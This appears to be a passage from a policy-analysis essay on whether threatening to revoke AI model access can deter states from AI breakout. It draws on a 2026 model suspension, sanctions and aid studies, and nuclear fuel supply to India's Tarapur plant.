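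When Fable 5 returned, many of its first users did not go back. In the first two weeks of July, it appeared in only 27 percent of proposals by Hua's group. Distrust is one possible reason, but Anthropic had also changed the product. Subscribers had to pay extra for it after 7 July, and the new filter sent harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8 more often. By late August, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on its models, according to Fortune (2026). Most businesses apparently found a cheaper model good enough, so the order had withdrawn a model that few of them would have paid much for.

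### How much leverage the suspension revealed

Hua's programmers lost little from the suspension because they could switch with almost no effort to Opus 4.8, a slightly weaker model from the same company, inside the same tool. A provider punishing breakout would withdraw Opus 4.8 and Claude Code as well, leaving the recipient to rely on something like GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind the frontier at its release. The small loss in June is therefore a poor estimate of what full revocation would do.

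Hua's study contains a hint that even a larger gap may matter little for routine programming. It also tracks developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five upgrades in 2026. The newer models generally scored 5 to 18 points higher on a standard programming test, yet the share of successful proposals changed by −0.9 points, with a range from −1.9 to 0.2. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do. This reasoning would not apply to tasks at the limit of what AI can do, such as finding unknown flaws in a country's banking software. According to Axios, losing the models set back American allies' cyber capabilities, but nobody has published a measurement of the damage.

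Timing also limited the harm. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days, hardly long enough to reorganize their work around it, although Vercel's customers were already sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. The suspension was also too short for a ministry to choose another supplier or install its own machines, and users who expected the models back soon had good reason to wait. The suspension therefore showed what Keohane and Nye call sensitivity, the harm before anyone adapts. A threat against breakout depends on what they call vulnerability, the harm that remains after people adapt, which such a short suspension couldn't show.

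No foreign government could have ended the suspension by changing its own policy, because the demand was on Anthropic. Within 18 days, the company had strengthened its safeguards and accepted closer supervision. It had no other government to turn to, so it had almost no alternative to complying. This loosely fits the logic of the compliance condition, but Anthropic had long favoured government testing of AI models, so it may not have given up much by making these concessions.

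The cutoff made future threats of revocation easier to believe, because Washington had shown that it could withdraw a model within hours and would accept losses for American users and an American company. But states could also conclude that keeping a bargain would not protect their access. Washington had cut off allies that had done nothing wrong, without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, usually without any remedy under their contracts. A recipient that expects to lose the benefits even if it keeps its word has less reason to keep it.

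A deliberate revocation would be easier to target than the June order. Lutnick's order applied to people by nationality, wherever they lived, so Anthropic had to shut everyone out. AI companies already block whole countries and close individual accounts. A provider that wanted to punish one government could therefore spare its own country's citizens. Domestic pressure to relent would then be weaker than in June, when the heads of American technology firms, including Nvidia's, urged the administration to restore access.

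### Two earlier cut-offs by companies

OpenAI and Anthropic had each tightened their restrictions on Chinese users before, on their own initiative. Both cut-offs were meant to last, so users had to find a replacement instead of waiting for access to return.

OpenAI did not offer its services in China, but Chinese developers reached its API through intermediaries and disguised connections. In late June 2024, OpenAI warned them that it would block this traffic from 9 July. Within days, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were offering free tokens and help with switching to their own models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said that its service for customers in China had not changed. A large business could therefore keep using the same models by buying them from Microsoft, while a small developer was more likely to need a Chinese supplier. There are no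 reliable counts of how many chose each option.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country that Anthropic did not serve, even if the subsidiary operated elsewhere. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu again offered free tokens, and developers could switch to its model by changing little more than an address in their software. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, removed Claude from the international version of its programming tool Trae that November, but Trae's users could still choose models from OpenAI and Google.

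In both cases, some of the substitutes were American. When a company acts alone, its domestic competitors are free to take its customers. A government can restrict all of them, and Washington began to do so when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Enforcement was also incomplete. Gordon reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, which requires access to the models' answers.

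Between 2024 and 2026, the Chinese substitutes changed more than the offers made to customers. In 2024 and 2025, Zhipu competed for customers who had lost access by offering free tokens and easy migration, much as any rival supplier might. In June 2026 the company, now called Z.ai, published GLM-5.2 under a licence that let anyone download and keep the model. It told potential users that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

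## What do sanctions and foreign aid show about rival suppliers?

When governments have cut off trade or aid to a country, another country has often replaced part of what was lost. Researchers have compared many of these cases statistically. They call the government that imposes sanctions the sender and the country it punishes the target. In an AI bargain, the provider is the sender and the recipient is the target.

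### Third countries that trade with the target

Sanctions should fail more often when someone else supplies the target, but for a long time researchers found little evidence of this. They had mostly looked for "black knights", governments that help a target for political reasons, as the Soviet Union helped Cuba under the American embargo.

According to the course notes *Sanctions Enforcement*, Early (2011) considered this search too narrow, because a company that only wants the business can also undermine sanctions, like the third child in Emerson's example, who takes no side. Early used trade data to identify "sanctions busters" of both kinds, with a cut-off of 5 percent and a three-year running average, so a country could count as one in some years and not in others. Early then used a multinomial logit, a statistical model for outcomes with more than two possible values, to compare the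 effect of political helpers alone with that of both kinds together.

Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) adds case studies to the statistics and concludes that sanctions busting is a serious and widespread cause of failure. The book distinguishes help through trade from help through aid. America's rich adversaries, such as the Soviet Union and Venezuela, mostly gave aid, while its large allies, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, were the most likely to take over the trade. Early considers trade much harder to counter than aid. Earlier studies had found no consistent effect of aid from black knights. *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Early, Cato Unbound, 2014) proposes comparing this aid with all the other aid the target receives, since a grant from Moscow is worth less if other donors leave at the same time.

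The course notes question both the 5 percent cut-off and the three-year average, and different choices might give different results. A bigger problem is that failed sanctions tend to last longer, which gives third countries more time to build up trade with the target. Some of the sanctions-busting may therefore result from failure rather than cause it. If Early is right about allies, though, a provider that watches only its great-power rival could overlook an AI company in a friendly country that wants the recipient's business.

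McLean and Whang (2010), in *Friends or Foes?*, examined which third countries matter most to the success of sanctions. They fitted a model of the sender's and target's decisions to sanctions data and found that senders were more likely to succeed with the support of the target's major trading partners. That support may matter less when the sender is itself the target's main trading partner, because those sanctions succeed more often anyway. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and trading partners also choose whether to cooperate. They may be more willing to join when the target is already isolated or the demand is modest, so their support could partly be a sign that the sanctions were already likely to work.

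A supplier's share of trade is also an imperfect measure of how hard that supplier is to replace, as Keohane and Nye's bauxite example showed. *The power to hurt and the effectiveness of international sanctions* (Kavaklı, Chatagnier and Hatipoğlu, 2020) came closer by using trade data on individual commodities. It found that sanctions were more likely to succeed when the senders had a comparative advantage in the goods they sold to the target, meaning that they produced those goods relatively efficiently. Sanctions were more likely to fail when the target exported many different goods or had a comparative advantage in what it exported.

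This fits well with the idea of a fallback. A buyer that loses the most efficient producer has to pay more for the same goods or accept worse ones, and a seller with varied exports can more easily find new customers. By this measure, the United States should have considerable leverage in frontier models, and somewhat less over countries that make equipment its AI industry needs. But comparative advantage reflects how an industry is organised over years, so trade data would have been slow to show how Kimi K3 changed the supply of coding models in one month.

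### What Russia could replace after 2022

Studies that count sanctions as successes or failures don't separate the size of the loss from the target's willingness to bear it. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues measured the loss itself in *Trade Sanctions* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries banned exports that had made up 36 percent of Russia's imports by value. Egorov and colleagues recorded which of 35 countries banned which of about 6,000 products, and when. They then compared banned imports with other imports before and after the invasion, and companies that had relied on the banned imports with other companies.

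| Measure | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of banned products from the countries that banned them | −62% |
| Imports of those products from countries friendly to Russia | nearly +150% |
| Total imports of banned products | −27% |
| Revenue of companies that had imported them | −14% |

Third countries replaced roughly half of what Russia would otherwise have lost. Almost all of the extra goods from friendly countries such as China and Turkey were made elsewhere, especially in the countries that had banned their sale to Russia. In the first two years, Russia mostly got round the sanctions by buying the same Western goods through middlemen, and rival manufacturers played a small part.

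Chinese developers similarly used intermediaries to reach OpenAI's models. But a provider that finds a reseller of AI access can cut off everyone who buys through it, whereas a machine tool keeps working after it crosses the border, as a chip generally does.

The companies' revenue was down by about as much in 2023 as in 2022, so they had not found a way to recover. In science and technology, revenue fell by about 20 percent. Keohane and Nye call this kind of lasting loss vulnerability. But the sanctions did not reduce Russia's imports of critical components for weapons, which suggests that a government can protect what it values most while the rest of the economy bears the losses. Average losses therefore overstate the pressure on the leaders, and Russia kept fighting throughout the study period.

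The main weakness is that every figure compares affected companies or products with unaffected ones. If an unaffected company took over an affected competitor's customers, the gap between them would be larger than the loss to Russia as a whole. If losses spread to unaffected companies, the gap would be too small. Egorov and colleagues found that companies suffered when their suppliers or buyers had lost imports.

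Third countries responded differently to the sanctions on Russia, and so did companies within them. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used shipping records from major neutral countries. Companies headquartered in a sanctioning country sent fewer banned products to Russia, while the neutral countries' own companies sent more. Companies that sold more to the sanctioning countries complied more. A rival AI supplier with many customers in the provider's country would likewise have more to lose from supplying a recipient the provider had cut off than one that sells only at home.

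### Threats that never became sanctions

Studies of imposed sanctions leave out the threats that worked best, because a state that expects sanctions to hurt will often give in before the sender imposes them.

The compliance condition shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose again that the gain from breakout, G, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The threat of revocation deters 60 percent of recipients with a fallback worth 4 and 20 percent of those with a fallback worth 8. The provider revokes the benefits of the rest, but none of them returns to the bargain because they had already allowed for this loss when they chose breakout. A researcher who studied only the revocations would find a success rate of zero in both groups, and might wrongly conclude that revocation never works and that the fallback makes no difference.

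The error can also go in the opposite direction, because a provider may not threaten recipients that have a good fallback. If it threatens only those with a fallback worth 4, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. If it had also threatened an equal number with a fallback worth 8, it would have succeeded only 40 percent of the time overall. Someone studying only the threats it made would overestimate how well threats would work on other states.

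Senders often impose sanctions that are unlikely to work. *Sanctions Enforcement* summarises a theory by Bapat and Kwon in which sanctions are weak when the two countries trade very little, because the sender has hardly anything to withhold. They are also weak when the countries trade a great deal, because the sender's own companies won't give up the business. Targets know this, so they refuse to concede in just these cases, and the sender then imposes sanctions.

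McLean and Whang's method partly addresses this problem, since it models the sender's decision and the target's response together. The result from Kavaklı and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the simple example. They found that comparative advantage and varied exports mattered especially in cases where senders imposed sanctions, whereas in the example the fallback makes no difference once sanctions are imposed. Perhaps targets often misjudge beforehand how easily they can replace what they will lose, and change their minds when they find out. A government receiving AI benefits could make the same mistake if it trusted benchmark scores and had never tried to run its ministries on the open model it had downloaded.

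Sanctions are usually imposed only after the threat of them has failed, so their low success rate is weak evidence against an AI bargain. If a bargain deterred every violation, no benefits would ever be revoked, but the same would be true if no member had ever been tempted to break it.

### Aid to Africa during and after the Cold War

Aid resembles the AI bargain more closely than sanctions do, because the donor offers a continuing benefit and asks for something in return. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, examined whether Western aid made African governments more democratic. During the Cold War, Western donors had strategic reasons to keep funding friendly governments, which could otherwise turn to the Soviet Union. This made it hard to believe that donors would stop the aid if those governments didn't hold free elections. The threat became more credible after the Soviet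 Union collapsed.

Dunning re-examined an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, which had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy. When Dunning separated the Cold War years from the years after, the effect appeared only in the later period. In the terms of the compliance condition, the end of the Cold War rivalry lowered f, the value of the fallback, and raised p, the probability that the donor would carry out its threat, though Dunning's argument is mainly about p.

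A comparison of the two periods cannot separate the effect of losing a rival donor from the effects of much else that changed at the same time. One-party rule had also lost its most powerful supporter and much of its prestige, and Western governments may have cared more about democracy once they no longer needed allies against Moscow.

*Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) found a similar break over a longer period, 1973 to 2010. On average, aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War. Afterwards, undemocratic governments that were particularly important strategically could still use aid to resist change. A donor may therefore be unwilling to punish a useful ally even when no rival is ready to support that ally instead.

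China's rise provides a second test, because it gave African governments an alternative again. Xiaojun Li found that aid from the rich countries of the OECD has done less to promote democracy in Africa since China became a major donor in the early 2000s (summarised in Shinn 2017, *Aid Conditionality in Africa*). The effect of Western aid thus rose when one rival disappeared and fell when another arrived. Together, these changes are more convincing evidence that rivalry matters than either is alone, because any other explanation has to account for both. The pattern could still be a coincidence, since Western donors' priorities in Africa also changed in the 2000s.

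### World Bank loans where China also lends

The World Bank lends to developing countries and often asks for economic reforms in return. *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2015) tested whether the Bank asks for less when a borrower has other sources of money. The data cover 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, with figures for Chinese aid starting in 2000. The average loan came with 36.5 conditions in 1988 and 7.6 in 2013.

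Some governments have turned to a rival lender instead of accepting conditions. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wanted it to open its markets, publish more about its finances and stop pledging oil as security for short-term loans. China offered a $2 billion loan secured on oil and repayable over 17 years, and Angola turned down the reform programme.

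The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, scaled back a Chinese deal to stay eligible for debt relief from its established lenders. In 2008 it was negotiating a deal worth $9.2 billion, at least 90 percent of its annual output, in exchange for mineral rights. The deal would have disqualified it from large-scale relief by the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors, and China was not going to replace that relief. The government cut the loan to $3 billion and withdrew its mines as security.

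Hernandez compared countries that received above-average aid from five "new" donors (China, India, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) with countries that received less. Among middle-income countries, those that received more of this aid had 14.6 World Bank conditions per project, compared with 24.1 for those that received less. Among low-income countries, the difference was less than one condition per project.

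In a statistical model that also accounted for debt, growth, voting at the United Nations and other influences, Chinese aid instead had its effect in the low-income countries, which Hernandez had expected to have less bargaining power. According to Hernandez, nearly tripling Chinese aid reduced the number of conditions by about 16 percent.

That figure is probably much too high. The results are marginal effects, which in this kind of model normally mean a change in the number of conditions. The effect for Chinese aid is −0.15, so nearly tripling Chinese aid would then remove about a seventh of one condition, or 1 percent of the conditions on a loan that has 15. Hernandez's reading would also imply that each additional economic sector in a loan more than triples the number of conditions, which is hard to believe.

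There are other reasons for caution. The effect of Chinese aid alone disappears when the model keeps only the statistically significant control variables. Aid from Kuwait has the opposite effect and can cancel out the effect of Chinese aid. The figures for Chinese aid come from media reports, because China does not publish its own. Later research found no effect of Chinese aid on how strict the World Bank's conditions were.

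Counting conditions is also a crude measure, since one demand to privatise an industry may burden a government more than ten demands for reports. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (2025) analysed the wording of 3,641 loan agreements and did not detect the influence of the Bank's powerful member states. That influence did appear when the researchers counted conditions, as earlier studies had. The result concerns shareholders, not China, but it shows that findings can depend on the measure used.

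Even if Hernandez is right, fewer conditions mainly show that a borrower got better terms when it signed. The compliance condition is about what happens afterwards. *Undermining conditionality?* (Watkins 2022) is closer to the AI bargain because it examines how Chinese assistance affects compliance with World Bank project agreements. But compliance depends on the lender as well as the borrower. Hernandez cites work by Svensson on about 200 World Bank reform programmes, in which the Bank paid out the money whether or not governments had carried out the reforms. Kilby found that borrowers who broke the conditions received less only if they were not political allies of the United States. Many borrowers may therefore have had little reason to comply even before Chinese aid was available, so a comparison of compliance with and without that aid has to separate the effect of a better fallback from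 the effect of the Bank seldom enforcing its conditions.

### Goods and loans compared with a published model

When China lends money to Angola, it has less to lend to other governments. Rescuing every government that dislikes the IMF's terms would cost more than China could sensibly spend, so it has to choose, and borrowers with oil or minerals to offer have a better chance. The threat to cut off Western aid can therefore stay effective against most recipients even after China has rescued a few.

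An open-weight model has no such limit. It also needs no black knight, because a developer that publishes a model to win customers at home also supplies states it never thought about. Publishing a model gives every state an alternative at once, much as the Soviet collapse removed one for a whole region. Dunning's comparison of two periods may therefore be a better guide to open-weight models than studies that compare countries with and without a rescuer.

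In another respect, aid makes rivals look more effective than they would be in AI. A dollar from China buys as much as a dollar from the World Bank, apart from the conditions attached, but a Chinese model may be months behind the model it replaces and worse at some kinds of work. Russia's difficulties are a better guide to AI models, because its companies could not buy equally good machinery from China. They are an even better guide to chips, which are also scarce.

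Sanctions are usually meant to make a government reverse something it has already done, and aid conditions often require leaders to accept reforms that could weaken their hold on power. An AI bargain instead requires a state not to start a project, which is probably easier to obtain because the government has not yet spent the money, hired the engineers or promised its public a national model. A state might therefore keep the bargain even if its fallback would be good enough to defeat sanctions. Nuclear supply agreements are closer to an AI bargain in this respect, because they also required states to refrain from something.

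## What happened when nuclear suppliers competed?

The Soviet Union soon answered America's Atoms for Peace with a similar programme, and Britain, Canada and France also sold nuclear technology, so a buyer who disliked one supplier's conditions could try another. In 1968 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made the exchange behind Atoms for Peace a general rule. States without nuclear weapons would promise not to build any and get help with civilian nuclear power in return. Gheorghe (2019) calls this deal a "grand bargain" in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*.

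Nuclear supply is the closest precedent for an AI bargain because the benefit and the forbidden project depend on the same technology. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, which remains in the used fuel and can be used in a bomb. A supplier could also withdraw the benefit by withholding the next fuel delivery. India's Tarapur power station had four fuel suppliers in turn, and three of them stopped deliveries because of India's nuclear policy.

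### Four suppliers for one power station

General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, India, under a 1963 agreement in which the United States promised fuel for 30 years. India accepted safeguards on the reactors, which let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the plant and account for its uranium and plutonium. These safeguards did not cover India's other nuclear sites. India also refused to join the NPT, which it called discriminatory because five countries could keep their nuclear weapons. It therefore never made the grand bargain's central promise, to forgo nuclear weapons.

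In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, not from Tarapur. The US Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which stopped nuclear exports to any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities ("full-scope safeguards"). India replied that the Act could not change a contract signed in 1963.

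According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, President Carter overrode the US nuclear regulator to approve two more shipments. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but a Senate motion to do the same failed 46 to 48. American supply ended in 1980.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the supply of fuel to India. In October, India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house of parliament that France would supply it on the terms of the 1963 agreement and a related 1971 safeguards agreement (Rajya Sabha, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). He said France had then asked for safeguards to continue after the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, and that India would refuse the fuel rather than accept this. In late November France signed a contract without full-scope safeguards, according to The Christian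 Science Monitor's *Apparent shift in French nuclear export policy fuels intense debate*. An Indian editorial, *Indo-French Ties* (Girilal Jain Archive), suggested that India's purchase of French Mirage fighter jets had helped, although India had agreed to buy them long before France gave way.

| Supplier | Period | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| United States | until 1980 | The 1978 Act required full-scope safeguards |
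| France | November 1982 (contract) to October 1993 | France now required full-scope safeguards too |
| China | after France, until 1998 | India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 |
| Russia | 2001 to 2004, with a new deal in 2006 | Supply was intermittent, and other exporters objected |

Sources disagree on when France stopped supplying fuel. The Congressional Research Service gives 1995, but two Indian articles, Kanavi's *Fuel for Controversy* (1993) and Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), give October 1993. The Acronym Institute cites a trade journal's report that China suspended its shipments after the 1998 tests and that Russia replaced China as supplier. India kept Tarapur under IAEA safeguards after 1993, but none of the four suppliers got India to accept safeguards on all its facilities.

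### What the cut-off cost

The United States stopped supplying spare parts as well as fuel. Kanavi reports that this forced India to lower each reactor's capacity from 210 to 160 megawatts, a loss of 24 percent. If both reactors had run all year, the lost 100 megawatts would have produced 876 million kilowatt-hours. At the price the state electricity board paid Tarapur, that electricity would have been worth about 500 million rupees, or roughly $16 million at the 1993 exchange rate. The board charged nearby factories three times as much, so the loss to the economy was probably larger.

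The plant also lost output while India waited for a new supplier. In October 1982, almost two years after the last American delivery, a member of the Rajya Sabha said it was running at 40 to 50 percent of capacity. The United States softened the embargo in 1983 by promising to supply safety-related parts for an Indian reactor if no other country would, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983).

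French uranium was as good as American uranium, but France did not replace the technology India had lost. Indian engineers had upgraded the two reactors at Tarapur, but by 1993 the newest reactors of that type produced 900 to 1,100 megawatts each, and Kanavi writes that India had "totally missed these developments". An AI recipient that replaced a withdrawn model with one nobody updates would have a similar problem.

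The cut-off also made India more self-reliant. The United States had sent finished fuel rods, while France sent uranium as a gas, which a plant in Hyderabad made into fuel. India also tested a fuel that contained plutonium from Tarapur's own waste. No foreign supplier could have cut off this fuel, but it would have been a poor fallback because operators would have had to reload the reactors every nine months instead of every 18.

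### Why Washington arranged its own replacement

The United States invited France to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors because a complete break with India might have ended the American safeguards. France was therefore not taking India's business as a commercial rival would. India claimed that, if the United States broke the contract, India could end the safeguards on Tarapur's used fuel, extract the plutonium and use it as it wished. French supply let the United States obey its own law while the inspectors stayed.

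The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief from the mid-1980s, argued that Washington still had leverage because France was acting on its behalf. It said the United States could suspend the French deliveries until India accepted permanent limits on the plutonium. But France continued to supply Tarapur until 1993, and India did not accept such limits.

An AI provider could face the same difficulty if its agreement exchanged benefits for inspections. If the provider withdrew the benefits, the recipient might expel the inspectors, and the provider could no longer inspect the recipient's data centres when it most needed to.

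Tarapur is only weak evidence that a substitute defeats the threat of revocation. India wanted a nuclear option mainly because of China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, and two small reactors were worth little by comparison. In the earlier example with a temptation of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit worth 2 per period would not deter even a recipient with no fallback, because the recipient would lose only 20. French fuel made it easier for India to refuse full-scope safeguards, but India would probably have refused them anyway.

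### When the great powers compete or collude

In Gheorghe's theory, suppliers that compete for sales offer buyers lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. Great powers, which usually don't want nuclear weapons to spread, can prevent this competition by organising the suppliers into a cartel with common rules. Gheorghe expects this to be easiest when there is only one great power and hardest when there are several, especially if their rivalry is intense.

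The most dangerous goods on this market are enrichment plants, which concentrate uranium, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. A country with reactors but neither kind of plant cannot make the material for a bomb.

India gained a great deal from the competition among nuclear suppliers in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955 while the Americans were arranging to build a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviet Union was offering. Britain, fearing that it was falling behind France and the United States, supplied the design for India's first research reactor. India refused to put its imports under international safeguards and made looser arrangements with each supplier instead. The Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology it obtained in these years were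 essential to its 1974 nuclear test.

That test led the United States and the Soviet Union to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. France and West Germany joined reluctantly, under pressure from both. Under the guidelines of January 1976, members would refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and the IAEA would inspect any they did sell. Members could still compete to sell reactors, which also came with safeguards.

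South Korea entered the market too late. It began looking for a nuclear option in 1969, when President Nixon announced that America's allies would have to do more for their own defence. It planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors if the French deal went ahead, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea and stop financing the reactors it had already sold there. South Korea began to give way in January 1976 and had abandoned the effort by 1981.

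Romania did better for a while. It turned down a Soviet reactor in 1967 because Moscow wanted the used fuel back, and later agreed to buy five from Canada. In 1978, after the NSG had begun operating, France sold it shielded chambers for handling used fuel, at a better price and with lighter inspections than an American company had offered. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe credits the stricter NSG of the 1990s with ending the project, but Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in 1989, and his successors may not have wanted a bomb. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, adds more cases, including China and Israel, which gained from competition, and Brazil and Iraq, which faced united suppliers.

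The overall numbers fit the theory. Ten countries have acquired nuclear weapons: seven in the 30 years to 1974, two in the next 16 years and one in the 24 years after that. But the first seven include the United States, which had nobody to buy from, and Britain, which Gheorghe does not list among the countries whose weapons programmes the market helped. Without those two, the number falls from five in the first period to two in the second, which is a less striking drop.

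Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, raises a more serious objection. The NPT, the NSG, nuclear-weapon-free zones and other agreements accumulated over the same decades, and they might explain the decline whatever the balance of power. Suppliers also learned from experience which exports were dangerous, something they did not fully understand in the 1950s but did after 1974. If so, even fierce rivalry will not make exporters as careless as they were in the 1950s. Early thinks the coming decades will be the real test, because Gheorghe predicts that weapons will spread faster as the world moves from one dominant power to several.

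The history of the NSG also raises doubt about how much rivalry matters. Gheorghe quotes the analyst Mark Hibbs, who found that Washington and Moscow cooperated in the group without interruption throughout the Cold War. Gheorghe classifies 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild rivalry, but the early 1980s were tense. Two hostile powers can apparently agree to restrict sales if both fear the spread of what they sell. Hibbs (2017) argues in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the members' rivalries now affect the group's important decisions, which suggests this fear is not always enough.

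### Why dependent states held back

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, attributes the same decline to the threat of sanctions. In the late 1970s, Congress made that threat credible by passing laws that required sanctions, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Miller finds that the threat deterred states from starting weapons programmes, though sanctions did not stop programmes already under way. Lists of sanctions miss much of this success because deterred states did not have to be sanctioned.

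The effect depended on how much a state had to lose. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes despite serious threats from their neighbours.

This correlation has another possible explanation. Many of the states that depended most on the United States were also under its military protection, so they had less need for a bomb. That protection may have discouraged them from seeking one partly by making them feel secure, as well as by giving them something to lose.

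Gheorghe and Miller can both be right, because a state needs both the means to build a bomb and a willingness to accept the consequences. Competition between suppliers gave India the means. South Korea faced united suppliers and also risked losing American support, so its case fits both accounts.

The two effects also reinforce each other. Suppose South Korea's ties with the United States were worth 10 a year, of which nuclear fuel made up 2, and the discount factor were 0.9. If a rival replaced all the fuel, South Korea would still lose 8 a year by losing those ties, or 80 in total, which is twice the temptation of 40 to build a bomb. If a suppliers' cartel also delayed the bomb by ten years, the temptation would fall to about 14, and the threat would work against a fallback worth up to 8.6 a year instead of 6. A provider can therefore tolerate a better fallback if it can make breakout slower.

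Miller's result suggests that an AI provider could threaten more than the loss of AI. A recipient may be able to replace the provider's model with an open-weight one, but that would not replace a lost alliance or export market. Carrying out such a threat would also hurt the provider more, particularly if the recipient is an ally.

### Where the suppliers' group failed

After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) tightened its rules. From 1992, members required full-scope safeguards before making new sales. But the group is voluntary, and its rules apply only to its members. North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was not a member.

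Members broke the rules too, or at least stretched them. In February 2001 Russia shipped fuel to Tarapur, although India still lacked full-scope safeguards. Russia relied on an exception for deliveries essential to a reactor's safety, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. The US State Department said the "overwhelming majority" of the 39 members had expressed strong concerns at a meeting two months earlier (Reeker (2001), in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*). Russia used the same exception in 2006, when Indian officials said Tarapur urgently needed fuel to avoid shutting down (Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006)).

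The United States had founded the NSG to contain India, but it later sought the largest exception for India. In 2005 President George W. Bush wanted a closer partnership with India and offered it full civilian nuclear cooperation. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to testing, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards, at Washington's request.

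India signed nuclear agreements with France and Russia within three months. The French company Areva sold India 300 tonnes of uranium, which helped relieve a shortage that had kept Indian reactors below full capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *India's first large uranium deal*. Arms Control Today notes that Russia's agreements did not specify whether supply would stop if India tested another weapon. An international commission later complained that the exemption had required no strong new commitment to disarmament or non-proliferation (Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Nuclear Chronology* (2011)).

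India had also learned from Tarapur. Its agreement with the United States included American support for a strategic reserve of fuel and, if supplies were disrupted, a joint effort to find other suppliers. A spokesperson for India's ruling party said the reserve would keep the reactors running even if other countries cut India off after a nuclear test. The State Department denied that the assurances covered this case. Still, India had persuaded its supplier to help it prepare a fallback, and an AI recipient might ask for similar help, such as a stockpile of chips or a copy of a model.

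India was excluded for 28 years, counting from the last American shipment, so governments can sometimes keep up a policy that hurts them for decades. That is much longer than the eleven periods of punishment that were enough to deter breakout in the earlier example with a fallback worth 4. But any state considering breakout can see that India was eventually readmitted without giving up its weapons.

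### How reactor fuel differs from AI

India's Tarapur reactors each needed about ten tonnes of new fuel every 18 months, and each delivery gave the supplier another chance to refuse. In late 1993, India expected its stocks to last until 1995 or perhaps a year longer. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can also cut off access, with much less warning for the recipient. A downloaded model needs no further deliveries, except eventually replacement chips.

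Nuclear plants are also hard to hide, and the IAEA filmed the fuel at Tarapur. Satellites can find the largest AI data centres, but not the 32 chips that can run Kimi K3. An inspector might therefore notice a recipient training a frontier model but miss the open-weight model it had set up as a fallback.

The NSG could also focus on a few especially dangerous goods, because enrichment and reprocessing are separate from running a reactor. AI has no such clear division, since many of the chips that run a model for a health ministry can also help train a new one.

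Few countries could export nuclear technology, and their companies needed a government's permission for each sale. So a small number of governments could control most of the market, though Russia and Pakistan showed how much damage one or two exceptions could do. A suppliers' agreement on AI could similarly cover chips and hosted models, but not open-weight models already published.

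## How good must the alternative be before revocation hardly matters?

French uranium worked as well as American uranium in Tarapur's reactors, but an AI fallback is usually somewhat worse than the service it replaces. A recipient considering breakout therefore has to judge how much worse the fallback is and whether that is acceptable.

### Two thresholds

The threat of revocation can fail to deter breakout even when revocation would still hurt the recipient substantially. In the earlier example, the benefits are worth 10 a year, breakout is worth 40 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the threat fails once the fallback is worth more than 6 a year. A recipient with a fallback worth 7 a year would still lose 30 in today's terms if the provider cut it off, but it would break out anyway because it would gain 40.

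The loss itself is negligible only when the fallback is nearly as good as the provider's AI. Any dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, but if a loss of 5 percent counts as negligible, the fallback must be worth at least 9.5. This upper threshold is the same whatever the recipient hopes to gain from breakout, whereas the lower threshold falls from 8 to 4 as that gain rises from 20 to 60.

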